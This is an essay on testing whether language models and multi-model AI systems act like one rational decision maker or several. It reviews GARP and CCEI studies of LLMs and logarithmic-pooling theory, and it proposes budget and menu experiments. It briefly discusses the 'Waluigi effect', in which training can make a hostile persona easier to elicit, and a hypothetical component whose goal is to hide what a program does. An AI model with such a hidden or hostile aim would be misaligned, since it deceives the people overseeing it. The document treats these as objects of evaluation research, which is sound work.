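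A perfect score also doesn't mean that a model reliably picks the better option. Before producing a token, a language model computes a number called a logit for every token it could produce. At the standard sampling setting, the odds of A over B are e raised to the difference between their logits. Buchanan and Foster show that this is the same as maximising utility plus random noise, with the logit as the utility. They then fitted a simple utility function to the portfolio choices,

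V = μ − β(σ² + μ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures dislike of risk. All twelve models were risk averse. They also estimated how much the logit rises when V rises by one unit, which was 1.482 for Gemma 4 and 0.039 for the smaller Llama 3.1 model.

If one portfolio is better than another by 5 units of V, Gemma 4 would pick the better one 99.9 percent of the time and Llama only 55 percent, leaving aside any preference for a label. Both models still score perfectly on monotonicity, because that condition depends only on which option is more likely. Llama's sampled answers could therefore contain many GARP violations even if one utility function fits its logits perfectly.

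### Moral questions with prices

Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, computed the CCEI for 39 models available in October 2024. The models rated their agreement with five statements from 0 to 5. One statement was that it is acceptable to withhold the truth to prevent emotional harm, and another was that machines may make moral decisions if they are more efficient.

The five ratings take the place of five goods. In each of 160 rounds, the model starts from an extreme set of ratings, such as 0 for everything, and has a budget of 12 to spend moving away from it. One rating costs 2 per point to move, and the other four cost 1. The starting point varies because a respondent, unlike a shopper, doesn't always want more. The model chooses from a list of 100 sets of ratings, drawn at random from those that cost exactly 12.

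Reported CCEIs ranged from 0.167 to 0.417. The highest was for a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose violations disappear only if one ignores every alternative that cost more than 5/12 of the budget.

These scores probably understate how consistent the models are. The test assumes that a model could have chosen anything within its budget, but the list of 100 options may have left out the ratings it would have chosen. Counting only the listed options as rejected would avoid this problem, though it would leave fewer comparisons.

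Seror therefore compared each model with 1,000 simulated choosers that picked at random from the same lists. Seven of the 39 models scored higher than at least 95 percent of the simulated choosers, and about two would be expected to do so by luck. The models as a group seem to show some consistency, but the evidence for any one model is weak. Several models picked the first option in every round, which is equivalent to choosing at random because the lists were random.

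Seror also estimated an ideal rating on each question for the seven models that passed. All 35 estimates lie between 2.2 and 3.1, which Seror interprets as a neutral moral stance. But the starting points are spread evenly over the extremes, so random answers should also give estimates near the midpoint of 2.5.

### Expert roles

Wen (2025), in *Economic Rationality under Specialization*, gave models expert roles such as "economist" or "biotechnology expert". Andrews reports that these roles substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

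A role can have the opposite effect on a different kind of test. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tested twelve models on questions from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people handle risk. Telling a model to act as a rational investor raised the probability of a rational answer by about 4 percentage points. Each of those questions has an answer that counts as rational, whereas GARP tests only whether choices are consistent with each other. The same prompt could therefore make rational answers more common and budget choices less consistent.

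A change of role could shift power between components of the model, and this could explain Wen's result if the GARP violations appear only when choices from different roles are combined. If the choices made in a single role already violate GARP, something else must be responsible.

Andrews recommends keeping the model's role fixed within each batch of questions, because an economist and a biotechnology expert may have different preferences. This makes sense when testing for a single decision maker. But if a model has several components, changing its role may be one of the easiest ways to shift their influence, and keeping the role fixed would hide those shifts.

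### The early result for GPT-3.5

The best-known result, also one of the oldest, comes from *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023). Chen, Liu and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to divide budgets in four areas: risk, time, sharing with others, and food. Its average CCEI was above 0.997 in every area, and it was more consistent than human subjects in a parallel experiment. Giving it a different age or gender made little difference to its consistency, but rewording the choices did affect it.

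Andrews points out that each task had only two goods and relatively few budgets. In *GARP-EFM*, Aguiar and Kashaev (2026) report an average CCEI of 0.870 for the 154 people in the laboratory experiment described earlier, who had three goods and 50 budgets. Because the tasks differed in difficulty, GPT-3.5's higher score doesn't show that it would have done better than those people on their task.

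Results since then have been mixed. Andrews reports that Mazeika and colleagues (2025) found that larger models mostly satisfy the axioms of expected utility, but later stress tests by Ajayi and colleagues (2026) found substantial inconsistency. Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the same axioms, though fewer when models reasoned for longer. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, concludes that the results depend on the prompt, model, version and subject, and don't show that a language model has a stable utility function.

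### What a high CCEI leaves open

If a language model satisfies GARP over thousands of budgets, one utility function can explain its choices. Any number of components can also explain them, just as a couple with constant bargaining power can choose like a single consumer.

For example, suppose that in the portfolio choices a model has two components with the utility function above, one with β = 0.002 and the other with β = 0.006, and its logits are the average of theirs. The average of the two utility functions is the same function with β = 0.004, so the model chooses exactly like a single investor with that attitude to risk. Passing the test therefore gives no reason to suppose that a model has several components, but it doesn't rule them out.

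A failed test is just as hard to interpret, because random sampling, a preference for the first label or a missing option can each produce a violation even in a model without a second component.

No published study appears to have run a collective test on a language model. The closest is another part of Seror's work, which built 500 mixtures of answers from the seven models that had passed, with 20 answers from each model in every mixture. For each mixture, Seror found the largest set of models whose combined answers satisfied a relaxed version of GARP, then the largest such set among the remaining models, and so on. Each pair of models was in the same set in between 24 and 48 percent of the mixtures.

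This resembles splitting a couple's purchases between two dictators, except that Seror knew which model had given each answer and kept each model's answers together. In a collective test on one language model, the computer would have to find the split.

Newer training methods may make GARP violations more likely. Developers often train a model on people's comparisons of its answers by first fitting a single reward function to everyone's judgements. Some recent methods drop the single reward function and allow for cyclic preferences, which can arise when people disagree. Rawat notes that nobody has yet tested whether models trained this way satisfy GARP.

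### A network as a pool of distributions

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to treat a network as composite, whatever its GARP results. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Lee and colleagues represent each component as a probability distribution over the same outcomes, and define its utility from an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. They chose this measure because language models learn by maximising the log probability of their training text.

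The measure treats a component's predictions as its preferences. This is a strong assumption, since a forecaster can predict rain without wanting it.

The components combine through logarithmic pooling. If component i has distribution Pᵢ and weight βᵢ, and the weights add up to 1, the whole model gives outcome o the probability

P(o) = P₁(o)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(o)^βₙ / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the components' utilities, much as in Chiappori's household. It is also the same as averaging the components' logits, as in the portfolio example.

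A component gains from the combination if its average utility is higher when outcomes follow P than when they follow its own distribution. Take two components and three outcomes, with equal weights:

| | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Component 1 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 0.01 |
| Component 2 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.19 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.902 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| Ordinary average | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

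Multiplying the two probabilities for each outcome and taking the square root gives 0.80 for A and about 0.044 for each of B and C. These add up to 0.887, and dividing each value by that total gives the pool, shown in the third row.

Component 1's utility is −0.22 from A, −1.66 from B and −4.61 from C. Its average utility is −0.540 on its own and −0.509 in the pool, a gain of 0.031. By symmetry, component 2 gains the same amount. Both gain because the pool makes A, the best outcome for both, more likely and keeps each one's worst outcome fairly rare. With the ordinary average, C is ten times as likely as under component 1 alone, and each component loses 0.265.

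### When every component can gain

Lee and colleagues prove that ordinary averaging can never help one component without hurting another. Averaging is like drawing a component by lottery and letting it decide alone. A component's baseline is its average utility when it decides alone. When component j decides, j's own distribution has the highest average log probability, so component i's average utility is at most j's baseline. Over the whole lottery, i's average utility is therefore at most the weighted average of all the baselines. At least one component's baseline is at or above that average, so the components can't all gain.

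Logarithmic pooling has the same limitation when there are only two outcomes, A and B. The pooled probability of A lies between the two components' own probabilities. Pooling therefore lowers the probability of A for the component that gave it the higher probability, and that component gains only if it prefers B, meaning its probability for A was below one half. The other component gains only if its probability for A was above one half, which is impossible because its probability was the lower of the two. If a model's only possible answers are A and B, as they nearly were in most of the portfolio questions, its answers can't come from two different components that both gain from pooling.

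With three or more outcomes, any number of components can all gain, as the example shows for two. Some sets of components can't all gain, whatever their weights, and neither can components that are all nearly identical to the whole. Even if a component gains, the smaller components inside it may lose. If every component of a distribution gains, any distribution close enough to it also has a set of components that all gain.

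Another of their theorems shows that any distribution that gives every outcome some positive probability is the logarithmic pool of as many different components as one likes. For two components with equal weights, we can multiply the model's probabilities by any set of positive numbers to get one component, divide them by the same numbers to get the other, and rescale each so that its probabilities add up to 1. The numbers cancel when the components are pooled. So we can't infer that a network has real parts just because its output can be divided up. Lee and colleagues accept that their components needn't correspond to anything identifiable inside a trained model.

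Lee and colleagues apply the theory to the "Waluigi effect", in which training a model to adopt a helpful persona can make a hostile one easier to bring out. If the weight on the helpful component rises, no component that pulls in the same direction loses weight, and the model's overall distribution barely changes, then some component that pulls the opposite way must gain weight to cancel the change. This conclusion depends heavily on the overall distribution barely changing, but developers who train a model to be more helpful usually want its behaviour to change. They also prove that, for a given small change to the model, bringing out the hostile persona and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the helpful one alone.

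### Joint benefit and Pareto efficiency

Lee and colleagues compare each component's position in the pool with what it would have had on its own, much as an agreement is compared with the disagreement point in Nash bargaining. Pareto efficiency instead depends on how a choice compares with the group's other options.

A pool can benefit every component without being Pareto efficient. In the example, each component gains 0.031 from the pool, but each would gain 0.317 if the model always produced outcome A. The logarithmic pool maximises the weighted sum of the components' utilities plus a measure of how spread out the distribution is. The second term keeps some probability on B and C, although both components would be better off without them. Efficiency also doesn't guarantee that every member gains. A household that spends everything on Ben is efficient, but Ann might do better on her own.

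This theory also has no real budget. The probabilities must add up to 1, which is like having 1 to spend when every outcome has a price of 1. These prices never change, so every distribution the model could produce costs the same. No distribution is therefore ever strictly revealed preferred to another, and no set of outputs could violate GARP. To test the theory with revealed preference, an experimenter would have to add trade-offs that vary from one choice to the next.

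## How a test for several decision makers could be applied to a composite AI system

An experimenter could create such trade-offs by asking an AI system to divide a budget at prices that change from round to round. Economists have published the theorems for shared goods, an experiment on pairs of students that could serve as a template, and results on how many rankings it takes to explain choices from menus. Nobody appears to have combined these into a test of an AI system. The design below is one way to do so. The parts without a cited source go beyond the published work, and no one has tried the design on a real system.

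Two kinds of system are worth testing. The first is a group of models that have to agree on a plan, such as a coder, a security reviewer and a documentation writer. The experimenter knows how many models there are, but not whether their agreements are efficient or whether any two have the same preferences. The second is a single network, where the experimenter doesn't know whether there are several sets of preferences to find.

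### Goods, prices and budget

Suppose the system has to plan work on a computer program. The goods are units of work on features, security and documentation. In each round the experimenter announces the price of each good in credits, and the system chooses how many units of each to buy with a fixed number of credits. The experimenter can carry out one of the plans so that the choices have consequences, just as each pair of students received one of the bundles they had chosen.

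The all-public model fits better than the all-private one because the plan produces a single program, and every component gets the whole of it, much as a couple shares a warm house. The experimenter therefore knows what each component "consumes", and only the personalised prices, which are what one more unit is worth to each component, are unknown. If a unit of security work costs 5 credits, for example, another unit might be worth 4 to the reviewer and 1 to the coder. The same model suits a single network, which also gives one answer shared by all its components.

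Some goods in a system of several models may be private. Models might compete for computing time or memory, and Krishnamurthy restates the private-goods test for engineered agents whose individual shares the analyst can't see. Logs often record how much computing time each model used, which would make it an assignable quantity. But the coder may have used two hours of computing time on a task that served only the reviewer's objective, so recorded use doesn't show which model benefited. If the logs record each model's own actions, even randomised ones, the linear test of Snow and Krishnamurthy applies instead. In a single network no quantity is assignable, because the experimenter would first have to know what the components are.

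The model also assumes that more of a good never makes a component worse off. A component whose goal is to hide what the program does might be worse off with more documentation. Its personalised price for documentation would then be negative, which the test doesn't allow. The experimenter can check for this by offering a choice between a plan and the same plan with extra documentation.

It also matters whether the system cares about the goods. In *Collective consumption models with restricted bargaining weights*, a separate group of pairs could take any part of their budget in cash. They still spent 65 percent of the budget on the wine, juice and sweets, which suggests they wanted these goods. An AI system could have a similar option to return unspent credits.

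### Why two goods are not enough

A task with only two goods can't rule out two components, just as it can't rule out an efficient couple, because each component might care about only one of the goods. Cherchye and colleagues note that this reasoning also holds for couples who share everything. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 two-good tasks, so no set of answers to them could have counted against its having two components.

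The experimenter can get around this in a system of several models by also running each model alone. Suppose features and security each cost 1 credit per unit, and the coder and the reviewer, each working alone with 12 credits, both choose 6 units of each good. When they work together with 20 credits, and features cost 1 and security costs 2, they choose 10 units of security and no features. Each could have bought that plan alone for 10 credits, so both prefer 6 units of each good. Together they could have bought 6 units of each for 18 credits, so their joint choice was inefficient. The experimenter needed only two goods to show this.

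Running each model separately assumes that it has the same preferences alone as in a group. Hubner's results cast doubt on the same assumption for single people and couples. A single network has no parts to run separately, so the test needs at least three goods.

### Budgets that can rule out two components

Suitable prices come from Cherchye and colleagues' example of a couple who spent 45 when their other two bundles would have cost 43. The budget is 45 credits in every round, and each plan lists features, security and documentation in that order.

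| | Prices | Plan chosen | Plan that combines the other two | Cost of the combined plan |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Round 1 | (5, 2, 1) | (8, 2, 1) | (2, 8, 8) | 34 |
| Round 2 | (2, 1, 5) | (2, 1, 8) | (8, 8, 2) | 34 |
| Round 3 | (1, 5, 2) | (1, 8, 2) | (8, 2, 8) | 34 |

As with the couple, at least one of the three plans is neither component's favourite. In the round when that plan was chosen, both components would have done at least as well with the combined plan, which has at least as much of everything as either of the other two. The combined plan would also have left 11 credits unspent, compared with 2 for the couple. The contradiction is much larger here because the components share the output, while the couple might have needed to buy the two bundles separately.

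The experimenter sets the prices but can't make the system choose these plans. Many other answers also rule out two efficient components, including any in which the system buys fewer than 3.6 units of each of the two cheaper goods in every round. In round 1, for example, the combined plan would contain fewer than 3.6 units of features, which cost less than 18 credits. It would also contain at most 9 units each of security and documentation, because 45 credits never buy more than 9 units of the most expensive good. Together those cost at most 27 credits, so the combined plan costs less than 45.

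Suppose the system had instead chosen (20, 1, 10) in round 3. Rounds 1 and 2 still violate GARP, because each plan would have been affordable in the other round with credits left over. But two components could have produced all three choices, with a coder that mainly favors features deciding rounds 1 and 3 and a writer that mainly favors documentation deciding round 2.

Ruling out more components requires more goods and more rounds. Cherchye and colleagues' recipe for M people uses M + 1 goods and makes a different one expensive in each round. Suppose the expensive good costs p and the others cost 1, and the system takes q units of the expensive good and 1 unit of each of the others. This plan costs pq + M. The plan that combines those from all the other rounds costs p + Mq, which is less whenever q is above 1 and p is above M. The expensive good cost 14 in the household example that ruled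 out five people, but with a shared output, any price above 5 would rule out five components.

### Running the experiment

Before testing an unknown system, the experimenter should try the procedure on systems whose make-up is known. One model with one fixed instruction should look like a single decision maker. Two copies of the model with opposed instructions should look like two decision makers if a program picks the plan with the highest weighted sum of their scores and the weights change between rounds.

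A single network with known preferences is harder to build, but Buchanan and Foster fine-tuned an openly available model to have risk attitudes they had set in advance, and its choices closely matched those targets. Someone could try training one network to switch between two such attitudes.

Three price lists are too few for a serious test. The students faced nine, which the researchers made by rotating the prices (8, 4, 1), (8, 3, 2) and (9, 3, 1) among the three goods. Adding the three lists in the table would give twelve. Each round should start in a fresh conversation, because a system that can see its earlier answers might copy them and so appear consistent. The model version should also stay fixed, and so should the role, as Andrews recommends.

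A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so the experimenter should repeat each budget many times. Two different answers to one budget cost the same, so GARP treats them as a tie, not a contradiction. The experimenter should not average them, because that would hide any groups the answers fall into. Suppose that in round 1 a coder decides half the time and chooses (8, 2, 1), and a writer decides the other half and chooses (1, 1, 38). The average is (4.5, 1.5, 19.5), which neither of them chose.

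Setting the sampling temperature to zero removes most of the randomness, because the model then always produces its most likely next token. But an answer with three numbers takes several tokens, and choosing the most likely token at each step doesn't always give the most likely answer.

The test for a single utility function comes first because it is quick, but a pass means little if the budgets don't vary enough. *Measuring Hidden Consumer Heterogeneity with Revealed Preferences* (Seror, 2025) shows this with the grocery purchases of 480 American households over 26 months. Seror repeatedly drew a few purchases from each household. On average, the pooled purchases of two households satisfied GARP 99 percent of the time, meaning that one consumer could have made them all. Seror then sorted all the households into groups whose pooled purchases satisfied GARP, and two households ended up in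 the same group only 37 percent of the time. Comparing each household with many others revealed differences that comparing two at a time had missed.

The same method could sort an AI system's answers, treating each run of the system through several budgets as one "household." Seror's simpler procedure takes the runs in random order and adds each one to the first group that still satisfies GARP with the new run included, starting a new group if none does. Repeating this many times shows which runs usually end up together. Seror warns that how often any particular pair is grouped together depends on the sorting rule, though the overall pattern is more stable. The method also assumes that preferences stay fixed within a run, so it could detect different components controlling different runs, but not a change of control during a run.

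If a single utility function cannot explain the system's choices, the experimenter runs the all-public test for two components, and then for three. Exact programmes for household data have handled only about 100 to 150 purchases, so it is more practical to draw many small sets of answers, each with one answer per budget, and record how many fail the test.

### How often other behaviour would fail

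A test with three rounds has almost no power to rule out two components. Two components taking turns can explain three answers unless every pair of answers violates GARP. Suppose a system spends its 45 credits at random, with every division equally likely. The probability that its round-1 plan was affordable in both of the other rounds is 7/92, or 7.6 percent, and by symmetry the same holds for its plans in rounds 2 and 3. Every pair violates GARP only if each of the three plans was affordable in both of the other rounds, so the chance of ruling out two components is at most 0.076³, or about 1 in 2,300.

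Repetition helps a great deal. A random answer has fewer than 3.6 units of both cheaper goods with probability 2.56 percent. With 100 answers to each of the three budgets, the chance that every budget has at least one such answer is

(1 − 0.9744¹⁰⁰)³ ≈ 0.79.

A whole set of answers fails if it contains such a trio, so random spending would fail at least 79 percent of the time.

But repetition also makes a single noisy utility function more likely to fail. If one in a hundred of its answers is this extreme, the same calculation gives a failure rate of at least 25 percent. A test that random choice usually fails may therefore also reject an ordinary model with a little noise.

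The experimenter would do better to count how often contradictions occur, by taking one answer from each budget, checking whether the trio rules out two components, and repeating this for every possible trio. If there are three components and each reliably takes over when its favourite good is expensive, nearly every trio would rule out two components. For the noisy model, about one trio in a million would meet the 3.6-unit rule. The experimenter can fit a single noisy utility function to the answers, simulate the whole experiment with it several hundred times, and check how often the simulated count is at least as high as the real one.

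This comparison depends on the formula assumed for the utility function and the noise. Aguiar and Kashaev's method assumes less, since it requires only that errors average zero, and it works for any model of choice that first-order conditions can describe. Earlier statistical tests needed the distribution of the errors, which researchers rarely know for shoppers. With an AI system, the experimenter can learn much of that distribution by asking the same question repeatedly.

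### Reading the results

| Result | What it supports | What else could explain it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One utility function fits, and random choices usually fail | A single decision maker is enough | Several components with constant weights |
| One function fails, but no more often than a noisy one would | No evidence of a second component | Components whose weights shift only a little |
| One function fails by more than noise explains, and two components fit | Two components with shifting weights | One component whose preferences changed between rounds |
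| Two components fail and three fit | At least three components, if they are efficient and stable | Two components that choose inefficiently, or one that dislikes a good |
| The answers fit only with nearly as many components as budgets | Very little | Almost any behaviour |

The third result would be the most interesting, and the experimenter should check it on new budgets. The two fitted utility functions limit which plans are efficient at any new prices. If the system's new answers fall within those limits much more often than random answers do, the two components are useful for prediction. If they don't, the fit to the old answers was probably too flexible.

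Two components fitted to a system of several models need not correspond to two individual models. Three models from the same training run may have the same preferences and behave as one component, while another model may account for two components.

### Prompts as distribution factors

An experimenter can change the system's instructions as well as prices. An instruction might shift influence from one component to another without changing either component's preferences or the system's budget set. It would then be a distribution factor, like divorce law for a couple, and the proportionality test would apply.

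Suppose all three goods cost 1 credit and the system normally buys 15 units of each. When the prompt mentions that a deadline is close, it buys 6 more units of features, 4 fewer of security and 2 fewer of documentation. When the prompt mentions that hackers attacked the client last year, it buys 3 fewer units of features, 2 more of security and 1 more of documentation. The second set of changes is the first multiplied by −½, so a single shifting weight can explain both. If the second prompt had still reduced features by 3 but had raised security by 4 and reduced documentation by 1, a single weight could not explain both sets of changes, and the experimenter would reject the hypothesis that the system has two components.

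Exact proportionality holds only for small shifts, and a change of role may be a large one, but there is also a version of the test for large shifts. With three goods and a fixed budget, the possible plans form a triangle. If there are two components, the efficient plans trace a single curve through the triangle as the weight moves from one component to the other, starting at one component's favourite plan and ending at the other's. Every prompt that changes only the weight must lead to a plan on that curve. With three components, the efficient plans can fill a whole area, so plans scattered across the triangle would be evidence against there being only two components.

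The test can fail if a prompt changes the components' preferences as well as their weights in the decision. Telling the system to act as a security expert, for example, may strengthen the coder's own preference for security. The curve then moves, and the experimenter may wrongly reject the hypothesis that the system has two components.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake and infer two components when there is only one. If each prompt changes the weight that a single component puts on security relative to everything else, the system's plans also trace a single curve, and it passes the test for two. Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuned model shows how this could happen, because training changed a single number in its utility function, its risk aversion.

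In a system of several models, the experimenter can avoid the problem by changing the voting rule. Counting the reviewer's vote twice without telling the models changes their influence but not their instructions. A single network has no voting rule to change, so the experimenter could instead vary the prices under each prompt. If each prompt fixes the weights, the answers under that prompt should satisfy GARP, and the same two utility functions should explain the answers under all the prompts together. If every new prompt requires another utility function, the prompts are probably creating the preferences attributed to components.

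Even a valid distribution factor would show only how influence shifts. Cherchye and colleagues note that researchers can identify the effects of distribution factors from household data, but not the level of each member's share unless they make strong assumptions about preferences.

### Choosing from a menu

Most tests of language models use a list of options rather than a budget. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, asked how many rankings it takes to explain choices from every possible menu drawn from N options. A set of rankings explains the choices if the option chosen from each menu is the best one on that menu according to at least one of the rankings. This is the situation-dependent dictatorship model applied to choices without prices.

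With N options, N − 1 rankings are always enough to explain the choices. Let b be an option that is not chosen from the full menu. For each other option a, write down a ranking with a first and b second. If a is chosen from a menu, a's ranking explains the choice. If b is chosen, at least one other option is missing from the menu, and the ranking that puts the missing option first has b as the best of the rest.

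Two components that take turns can explain any choices among three options, but not all choices among four. Suppose a system chooses a from the full menu {a, b, c, d}, b from {a, b, c}, d from {a, b, d} and c from {a, c, d}. Whichever component chose a from the full menu must rank a first, so it would have chosen a from the other three menus too. The other component must therefore have made the last three choices, which means it prefers b to c, d to b and c to d. No ranking allows this cycle.

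Kalai and colleagues also proved that as the number of options, N, grows, the share of all possible choice patterns that fewer than N − 1 rankings can explain falls to zero. If just two rankings could explain a system's choices among twenty options, those choices would therefore have a lot of structure.

The smallest number of rankings that explains the choices may differ from the number of components, though. Kalai and colleagues consider a voter who always picks the median candidate on a left-right scale. With 100 candidates, explaining this takes more than 40 rankings. They suggest that a better explanation may be two opposed rankings that the voter tries to balance. Two components that compromise could also require many rankings, because the method assumes that a single ranking decides each choice.

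A menu can also convey information. In an example from Luce and Raiffa, a diner chooses chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. Fitting both choices takes two rankings of the dishes, but the diner may have inferred from the frog's legs that the kitchen is good. An AI system might likewise learn something from an extra option.

Efficiency alone doesn't rule out any choice when the options are an unstructured list. If one component's ranking is the exact reverse of the other's, every option is efficient, because any option that one component ranks higher is ranked lower by the other. For the test to rule anything out, the experimenter has to know something about the components' preferences.

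It is enough to know that more of each good is better, and the three plans from the budget test then give a simple menu test:

| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question 1 | (8, 2, 1) | (3, 9, 9) |
| Question 2 | (2, 1, 8) | (9, 9, 3) |
| Question 3 | (1, 8, 2) | (9, 3, 9) |

In each question, option 2 has more of every good than either of the option 1 plans in the other two questions. A system that picks option 1 all three times can't consist of two efficient components. Each component has a favourite among the three option 1 plans, so at least one plan is neither component's favourite. In the question with that plan, both components would have preferred option 2, because it has more of every good than either component's favourite. None of the three answers is odd by itself; for example, someone who cares almost entirely about features would choose (8, 2, 1) over (3, 9, 9).

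Picking option 1 at least twice rules out a single utility function, and picking it all three times rules out two components. A system that answers at random would pick option 1 at least twice with probability 1/2 and all three times with probability 1/8. With ten independent sets of questions, random answers would have a 74 percent chance of ruling out two components at least once. This test is far more powerful than three rounds of budgets, and it doesn't assume convex preferences.

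Each answer is a single token, so for an open model the experimenter can read the odds from the logits, as Buchanan and Foster did. For a closed model, the experimenter can estimate the odds by repeated sampling. Either way, the experimenter should average over both orders of the options to cancel any preference for the first label.

### Whether the components are real

One objection is that the components of an AI system may not make efficient joint choices. Models working together may miss changes that would benefit them all, and a logarithmic pool, which Lee and colleagues use to describe a single network, can leave every component worse off than necessary. The test would then reject the hypothesis of two components even though both exist. When the components share one output, the experimenter could also try the non-cooperative model. If that model fits and the efficient one doesn't, the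 components may be failing to coordinate.

The components' preferences may also be unstable, but this is easier to deal with than in a household. A couple's tastes can change over nine years of surveys, whereas an experimenter can use the same network, with the same weights and no memory of earlier rounds, for every question. Changes in wording can still affect how the network interprets a prompt, so the wording should vary as little as possible.

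A more basic objection is that calling something a component may only redescribe the choices. Enough rankings will explain any choices, and Lee and colleagues prove that any network's output can be split into any number of components. Kalai and colleagues accept that an explanation becomes less appealing as it uses more rankings, but add that it also matters how simple the rule is for when each ranking applies. In the restaurant example, one ranking applies when frog's legs are on the menu and the other when they aren't.

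The same standard would suit an AI system. Choices under new budgets could contradict the claim "The writer decides whenever documentation costs more than 3 credits", but not a list of which component decided each past round, because the list covers only those rounds.

Finally, passing the test doesn't locate the components inside the network. Two utility functions may summarise the system's choices well even if no part of the network corresponds to either. To connect the utility functions to parts of the network, researchers would have to intervene on the network itself. If turning some internal activity up or down moved the system's plans along the same curve that the prompts had traced, at several different sets of prices, that would be evidence that the activity controls the balance between the two sets of preferences, though it still wouldn't show where either set is stored.
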